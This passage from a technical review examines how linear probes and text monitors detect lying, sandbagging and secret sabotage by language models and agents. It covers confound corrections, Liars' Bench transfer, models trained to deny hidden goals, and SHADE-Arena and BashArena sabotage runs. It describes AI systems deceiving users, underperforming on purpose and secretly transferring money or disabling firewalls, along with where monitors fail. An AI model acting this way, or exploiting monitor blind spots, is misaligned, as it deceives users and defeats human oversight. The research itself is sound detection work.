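|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 0.724 |

A difference of two standard deviations is large. If the activations are roughly normal along that direction, a probe using it would have an AUROC of about 0.92, yet the pipeline missed all ten. Finding no knowledge–reasoning signal after the correction is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and the researchers say moderate effects could have gone undetected.

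It isn't clear how much of the insensitivity comes from the correction. The pipeline also keeps only the principal components that explain 95 percent of the variance, which may discard much of a signal planted in a random direction, and 16 subjects is a small sample for a statistical test. Planting the same signals without the correction would have shown how much the correction contributed.

A correction can hide a moderate signal while leaving plenty of nuisance information in place. The corrected activations still identified which of the 16 subjects a prompt came from, with scores of 0.77 to 0.96 where chance was 0.06. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover much of a text's language or source after LEACE.

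### A correction noisier than the result

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looked for signs that a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Braun trained probes to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions. The two sets may also differ in surface features of the text, so the method needs to correct for these.

One correction subtracts the accuracy of a text-only baseline from the probe's accuracy. Braun simulated this with no contamination and found that the test gave a false positive 3 percent of the time with 96 baseline features and 99 percent of the time with 1,200. The larger baseline had too few examples to learn from, so its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 percent and the subtraction removed too little. Reporting a probe's lead over a bag-of-words classifier with thousands of features carries the same risk.

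Braun's final method measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, then subtracts the corresponding profile for two groups of reference questions. The model has never seen either group, but the groups differ in their surface features, so the subtraction removes the part of the profile that comes from the text. In simulations, this kept false alarms close to the intended 5 percent.

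The real test used a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had inserted 7 or 50 copies of randomly selected questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, into its training data. One of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075, an apparent detection, but the subtracted profile depended on how Braun had divided the reference questions. Over eight random divisions, its standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the null distribution used to calculate the p-value.

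If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add:

σ_total = σ₀ √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 σ₀

A result 2.4 standard deviations from zero is then only about 1.5 away. Braun's own calculation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and the study reports no detection. Two other results suggested a false alarm. Fifty copies gave weaker evidence than seven, and the effect changed sign when the probe read only the question instead of the full record.

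Braun's adjustment is approximate because the subtracted profile and the main result share some reference questions, so their errors are probably not quite independent. The study also leaves open whether models represent familiarity at all. It does show that a correction can remove a bias but add enough noise to undo the result, a problem its simulations had not revealed.

### Checking the whole pipeline

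Several checks can help detect these failures, and each has to test the correction as well as the probe. The first is to calculate the AUROC within each template and average the results, before and after the correction. Subtracting the same constant from every prompt in a template can't change how a fixed probe ranks those prompts. If the within-template score falls after retraining, or after a method such as projection, the correction has probably removed real signal. If only the pooled score falls, the cause may be the loss of a template shortcut or the shrinkage from centring.

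The second check is to shuffle the labels and rerun every step, starting with the correction. The builder should shuffle within each template, so that template A keeps its 90 percent of "deceptive" labels, because an ordinary shuffle would break the link between label and template and hide the problem. The table shows the results of these checks for the worked examples.

| Correction | Pooled AUROC | Within-template AUROC | Pooled AUROC after shuffling within templates |
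|---|---|---|---|
| Centring, real difference of 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Label protected, fitted on training prompts, pure noise | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Label protected, fitted on all prompts, pure noise | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The within-template score detects the second case but not the third, where test labels have leaked. Shuffling detects both. Neither check is possible under full confounding, because each template contains only one label.

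If prompts come in groups, such as subjects or sources that each have one label, the builder should shuffle the labels of whole groups. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad showed this by dividing MMLU subjects alphabetically, which should mean nothing to a model. When they put examples from every subject in both the training and test sets and shuffled the labels of individual examples, the probe scored 0.802 with p = 0.0001. When they held out whole subjects and shuffled the labels of whole subjects, it scored 0.574 with p = 0.228.

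A builder can test the correction on data with no real template difference to remove, as in Antonsson and Melsted's experiment. The builder randomly splits the prompts from one real template into imaginary templates, corrects for the split, and compares the probe's score with the original score. Repeating the correction on random subsets of the training data is also useful. If the probe's score varies more between these runs than the improvement the builder wants to report, the improvement may be noise.

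To confirm that a nuisance factor is gone, the builder should train a new classifier for it on the corrected activations, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends. The old classifier's failure is only weak evidence that the factor is gone, because other directions may still carry it.

Planting a known signal is the most demanding check. The builder assigns an arbitrary label with the same imbalance across templates as the real one, shifts the activations of one class by a known amount, and runs the full pipeline with and without the correction. Planting the signal along a random direction makes the test harsh, so the builder should also plant it along a direction the model is known to use, such as one that separates true from false statements. Repeating the test with signals of several sizes shows the smallest one the pipeline can reliably find. If a deception probe's performance falls to chance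 after correction, and the pipeline also misses planted signals of a plausible size, the builder can't conclude that the original probe relied only on the template.

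## Testing a finished probe on new kinds of data

After settling on a probe, builders usually test it unchanged on a dataset from another source. A good score on this transfer test is persuasive only if the nuisance factors that correlated with the label in the training data no longer do so in the new data.

### What the new data must change

Suppose a builder trains a deception probe on trivia answers in which the lies are long, invented stories and the honest answers are a few words. The builder then tests it on the same people's answers to history questions, where the lies are again much longer. A probe that detects only length will do as well as before, so a good result doesn't show that the probe detects lies.

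The builder runs a second test on customer-service chats. Honest agents explain the refund policy at length, while dishonest ones just claim refunds are impossible. The length probe now gives honest replies higher scores than lies.

The table gives AUROCs for three imaginary probes. A lie adds 1 to the score of a probe that detects lying, a long answer adds 3 to the score of a probe that detects length, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

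| Test data | Detects lying only | Detects length only | Detects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies long, honest answers short (as in training) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| All answers equally long | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Length unrelated to the label | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Lies short, honest answers long | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

On data like the training set, the probe that detects only lying looks the worst of the three. The probe in the last column responds to lies as strongly as the first probe does, even where its own score is 0.08. Averages can also mislead, as this probe's scores in the first and last rows average 0.54, which looks like chance, although both scores are far from it.

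To find out whether two datasets share a confound, the builder can train a surface baseline, such as a length or bag-of-words classifier, on the probe's training data and apply it unchanged to the new data. If the classifier scores 0.9 on the new data, a score of 0.9 from the probe is little evidence that it detects anything more than the confound. If the classifier falls to chance while the probe still scores well, the probe must be using information that the classifier's features don't capture.

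A drop in a probe's performance is easier to interpret when the test changes only one thing. Kumar changed only the tone of the answers, whereas the small-model tests on Apollo Research's datasets changed the scenario, the format and the kind of lie all at once.

### A reversal on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains several kinds of lie told by open models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* used four of its test sets to study which lies transfer. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, the set of paired honest and dishonest replies. The table shows AUROCs for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths in the network. The last column shows results for a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question.

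| Test set | What counts as a lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claiming a property, such as being human, that the model believes it lacks | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, choice | Choosing an answer the model believes is wrong | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
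| Harm pressure, knowledge report | Denying knowledge of a hazardous topic | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The scores in the last row are consistently reversed. The paper concludes that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge. A nuisance factor could also explain the reversal. The lies in this set are all denials, which sound cautious and resemble refusals. A probe that learned to treat cautious replies as honest would rank these lies as more honest than the truthful answers, however the model represents lying. The high score in the last column doesn't rule this out, because a probe could tell denials from admissions by their wording. The paper also suggests that the gap between the training data and these prompts contributed to the reversal. On Gemma-2-27B, the reversal was weaker, with a score of 0.35.

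No single kind of training lie transferred best to every test set. At the deeper layer, fabrications worked best for the convincing game and omissions for both harm-pressure sets, perhaps because leaving something out resembles denying knowledge of it. For the gender secret, the best probe used no DolusChat examples at all. Mixing all three kinds (fabrications, omissions and exaggerations) never worked best. The study did not test these differences for statistical significance, so the exact order may not be reliable.

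More complex probes helped little. Logistic regression averaged 0.47 over the four sets and two depths, compared with 0.42 for a probe with quadratic terms and 0.48 for a probe restricted to two dimensions, one for truth and one for negation. On Gemma, the quadratic probe did somewhat better than logistic regression, with 0.54 against 0.49 at the single depth tested.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a language model check the answers that the harm-pressure choice set treats as correct. For Llama 3.3 70B's replies, the checker's judgments conflicted with 13 percent of the labels on honest examples and 34 percent on lies. If every conflict meant a wrong label, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77.

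### Hiding the text that reveals the behaviour

Test transcripts often contain text that reveals the behaviour, such as an instruction to underperform or reasoning in which the model plans to do so. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper, Boxo and colleagues filtered out this text in tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers who evaluate text monitors routinely remove such evidence, so a probe that can still read it has an unfair advantage when compared with those monitors.

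However, deleting an instruction to underperform also removes the model's reason to underperform. The probe may then have no intention to detect, as when lies are recorded without the instruction that prompted them.

The team also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. In the workshop version of the study, probes had an AUROC of 0.58 on the models trained for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe may have relied on admissions in the text, but the trained models may also sandbag without representing what they are doing. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of existing trained models and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding.

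Boxo's essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* describes further problems with specially trained models. Their replies may differ from those of ordinary models in length, style or language, which adds confounds when comparing a deceptive model with a benign one. To judge whether a score is unusually high, a researcher also needs to know how scores vary among benign models, and that variation may depend on their training. Comparing a model's lies with its own honest replies avoids some of these problems.

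### Whether a probe must beat a reader

The obvious baseline for a probe is a language model that reads the transcript. If the goal is to monitor with less compute, a probe that only matches the language model is still useful. But to support a claim that it detects something hidden, the probe has to outperform a language model given the same text, because if they tie, the probe may be detecting what is already visible.

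*The Oversight Gap* (2026) argues that several properties important to alignment concern two runs of a model, so no single transcript can show a violation or rule one out. Whether a model is sandbagging, for instance, depends on what it would have done under other circumstances. A reader given one transcript may therefore do no better than chance. Beating that reader is a weak test, so the probe's score should also exceed a suitable null score. A probe on a single run is limited too, because the activations don't contain the other run, but it can succeed if the model represents an intention to underperform.

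### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. They trained two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to have behaviours such as fabricating citations, answering English maths questions wrongly, or assuming that every user is a woman. The models mention the behaviour in their private reasoning but deny it to users.

The team kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike the training data. One task asked for a French translation whose word endings depend on the user's gender. Models trained on the newer Qwen version used the intended gender 78 percent of the time, and those trained on the older one 60 percent. On new maths questions, the sandbagging models reasoned about underperforming 94 percent of the time.

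The team controlled for surface cues by mixing questions about the hidden behaviour with similar questions about behaviours the model doesn't have. For example, a model that hides its belief about the user's gender might also be asked whether it knows the user's age. It denies both, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting denials.

The table compares how three detectors perform on these models and on lies that the team elicited with system prompts. The instruction-pair probe follows Goldowsky-Dill's method, and the "Did you lie?" probe is the one that failed under shared personas. The third detector classifies the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged.

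| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked many trained lies correctly, as its AUROC shows, but its balanced accuracy makes it look useless because its threshold was in the wrong place. The team had set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies to Alpaca prompts, and scores on questions about hidden behaviour evidently fall in a different range. If the scores in both classes follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold.

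The two probes seem to have done worse for different reasons. When the team gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as a system prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its later drop probably came from the fine-tuning. The instruction-pair probe was already at chance in this test, which suggests that it doesn't transfer to this kind of lie.

The text monitor was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and the model's private reasoning without the system prompt. Its balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82, better than any of the three detectors, partly because the team had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. The monitor did much worse without such reasoning, scoring 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.84 for the instruction-pair probe. But that probe may have benefited from the instruction to lie, which the monitor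 couldn't see.

Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in the code behind an often-cited result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Their code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the honest replies, but the probe compares the threshold with each reply's average score. When the threshold was set using reply averages, the share of lies caught in the role-play test fell to 73.2 percent. The original threshold may have been too low because short honest replies scored higher but pooling gave more weight to long ones.

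### A larger training set and tests of sabotage

*Telling FIBS* provides the strongest evidence that probes can work well on unfamiliar data. Its training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources (called "families"), each labelled by whether the last reply contradicts something the model knows. Most of the transcripts consist of an honest or dishonest answer from an existing dataset, a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply that may also be honest or dishonest. All four combinations occur, so an earlier lie doesn't reveal whether the final reply is dishonest.

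The team balanced the labels exactly, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each family at 8,000 examples. Where models had written their own lies, the team also added prepared replies so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

The simplest of the four probes averages the outputs of logistic regressions from six layers, each reading one token. Another uses a small neural network in place of each regression. The other two combine many tokens and layers. The covariance probe uses the average activation and how activations vary together, and the axial probe is a small transformer. In most tests, the team asks the model a follow-up question, inserts "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and subtracts one score from the other. This cancels any effect of the conversation that is the same for both answers.

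In the sabotage tests, AI agents received an ordinary task and, in some runs, a system prompt with a secret second task, such as transferring money to a stranger or disabling a firewall. A language model marked the first step that served the secret task. That step and all later ones are positives, and all other steps, including those from honest runs, are negatives.

On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The text monitors saw the agent's messages and actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. The table gives results for BashArena, a set of programming and system-administration tasks. The monitor columns show the best result among Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and the agent's own model. Recall is the share of positive steps flagged at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

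| Agent | Monitor recall | Covariance probe recall | Monitor AUROC | Covariance probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 73% | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | 66% | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| Kimi K3 | 76% | 92% | 0.978 | 0.991 |

The AUROCs are nearly equal, but the probe caught many more steps at a low false-alarm rate. The gap is partly due to the commercial monitors sometimes refusing to assess a step. The team counted a refusal as maximum suspicion, so even a small share of refusals on harmless steps could leave a monitor with no usable threshold. But a monitor based on Kimi K3 almost never refused, and it still caught 25 to 28 percentage points fewer of Qwen's steps than the probe did. When Kimi K3 was the agent on SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the best probe, catching 65.1 percent of the steps compared with 64.5 percent.

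The comparison isn't entirely fair to the monitors, because the activations come from a model that has the secret instruction in its context. A probe might detect only that instruction. Such a probe would give high scores to every step in the sabotage runs, including those before the sabotage began. With Qwen's mix of steps, its AUROC would be about 0.83 on SHADE-Arena and 0.73 on BashArena. The actual AUROCs are much higher, so the probes must use more than the instruction. But within a sabotage run, the positive steps always come later than the negative ones, so a probe that detected the instruction and also gave higher scores to later steps could exceed these figures. Comparing steps at similar positions would test whether the probes rely on position.

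A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step can produce false alarms in a large share of runs. Qwen's honest runs averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If false alarms were independent and equally common at every step, a run of average length would have a 27 percent chance of at least one false alarm on SHADE-Arena and a 54 percent chance on BashArena.

Complex probes were clearly better for only one agent. On SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3, the averaged logistic regressions had an AUROC of 0.89, while the covariance and axial probes had 0.98. For the other larger models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of each other. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, the averaged regressions detected the most sabotage at the 1 percent rate.

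### The same denial, true and false

*Telling FIBS* also tested deception that the visible text doesn't reveal. It used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and added an eighth, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider. Each model lied when it denied having its own hidden goal and told the truth when it denied having the other models' goals. The team removed the models' private reasoning before computing the activations.

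The axial probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that sandbags on maths. The median was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the averaged logistic regressions. The model's preference for "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had responded truthfully also had a median of 0.91. The models' answer probabilities apparently already revealed the lie, so the probe added little in this test.

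Within each model, the topic of the question determines the label, because all the lies concern one goal. The probe wasn't trained on these questions, but its score could still vary with topic. In one of two checks for this, the team compared the same denial from two models, one with the goal and one without, and got an AUROC of 0.995. This holds the topic fixed but compares different models, so Boxo's objection applies.

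The second comparison uses only one model. The cloud-provider model pursues its goal only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. For these customers, the probe separated the model's denials of this goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, both kinds of denial should be honest, so the AUROC should be about 0.5, but it was 0.745. The topic or a trace of the training therefore raised the scores somewhat, although only 2 percent of these denials crossed the alarm threshold.

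*Telling FIBS* reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for its axial probe and 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe, using their seven models and honest answers to control questions. In this test, the axial probe's context included the private reasoning, which states the hidden goal and may have helped the probe. The paper estimates that at the best layer, probe design accounts for about 0.09 AUROC of the gap. The rest could come from the training data, the questions or other differences between the two studies.

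The lies in two further tests are less hidden than they seem. In one test, a misleading answer key makes a model argue for an answer it doesn't believe. In the other, models developed in China give false answers about political topics. A reader who knows the correct answers could detect many of these lies from the text, and a language model labeled the political answers in this way.

### A reporting template

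A short table can make a transfer test's result much easier to judge. The example applies the axial probe to the eight models with hidden goals, with the reasoning removed.

| Item | What to report | Axial probe in *Telling FIBS* |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The property, the kind of text and the comparison | Detects false denials of a model's own hidden goal, compared with its honest denials of other goals |
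| Scores by condition | AUROC for every test set | 0.63, 0.81, 0.83, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.997 |
| Surface baseline | How well the text alone predicts the label | The question's topic gives the label away within each model |
| Simple alternative | Score of a text monitor or the model's own report | Median 0.91 for the model's own report, the same as the probe |
| Null score | Score of the same probe where the property is absent | 0.745 for the cloud-provider model with free users |
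| Worst held-out group | The lowest score, with the name of the group | 0.63, sandbagging on maths |
| False alarms at the operating threshold | Honest replies flagged and lies caught, and how the builder set the threshold | Under 2% of honest denials flagged and 5 to 94% of lies caught (median 40%), with a threshold set on the same honest denials |

The last row matters most to anyone deploying the probe. Despite a median AUROC of 0.91, the probe missed most of the lies in the typical model. The threshold came from the test data, so the false-alarm rate on new conversations could be higher. A builder should set the threshold on separate honest conversations and report how many false alarms it produces on the test set.
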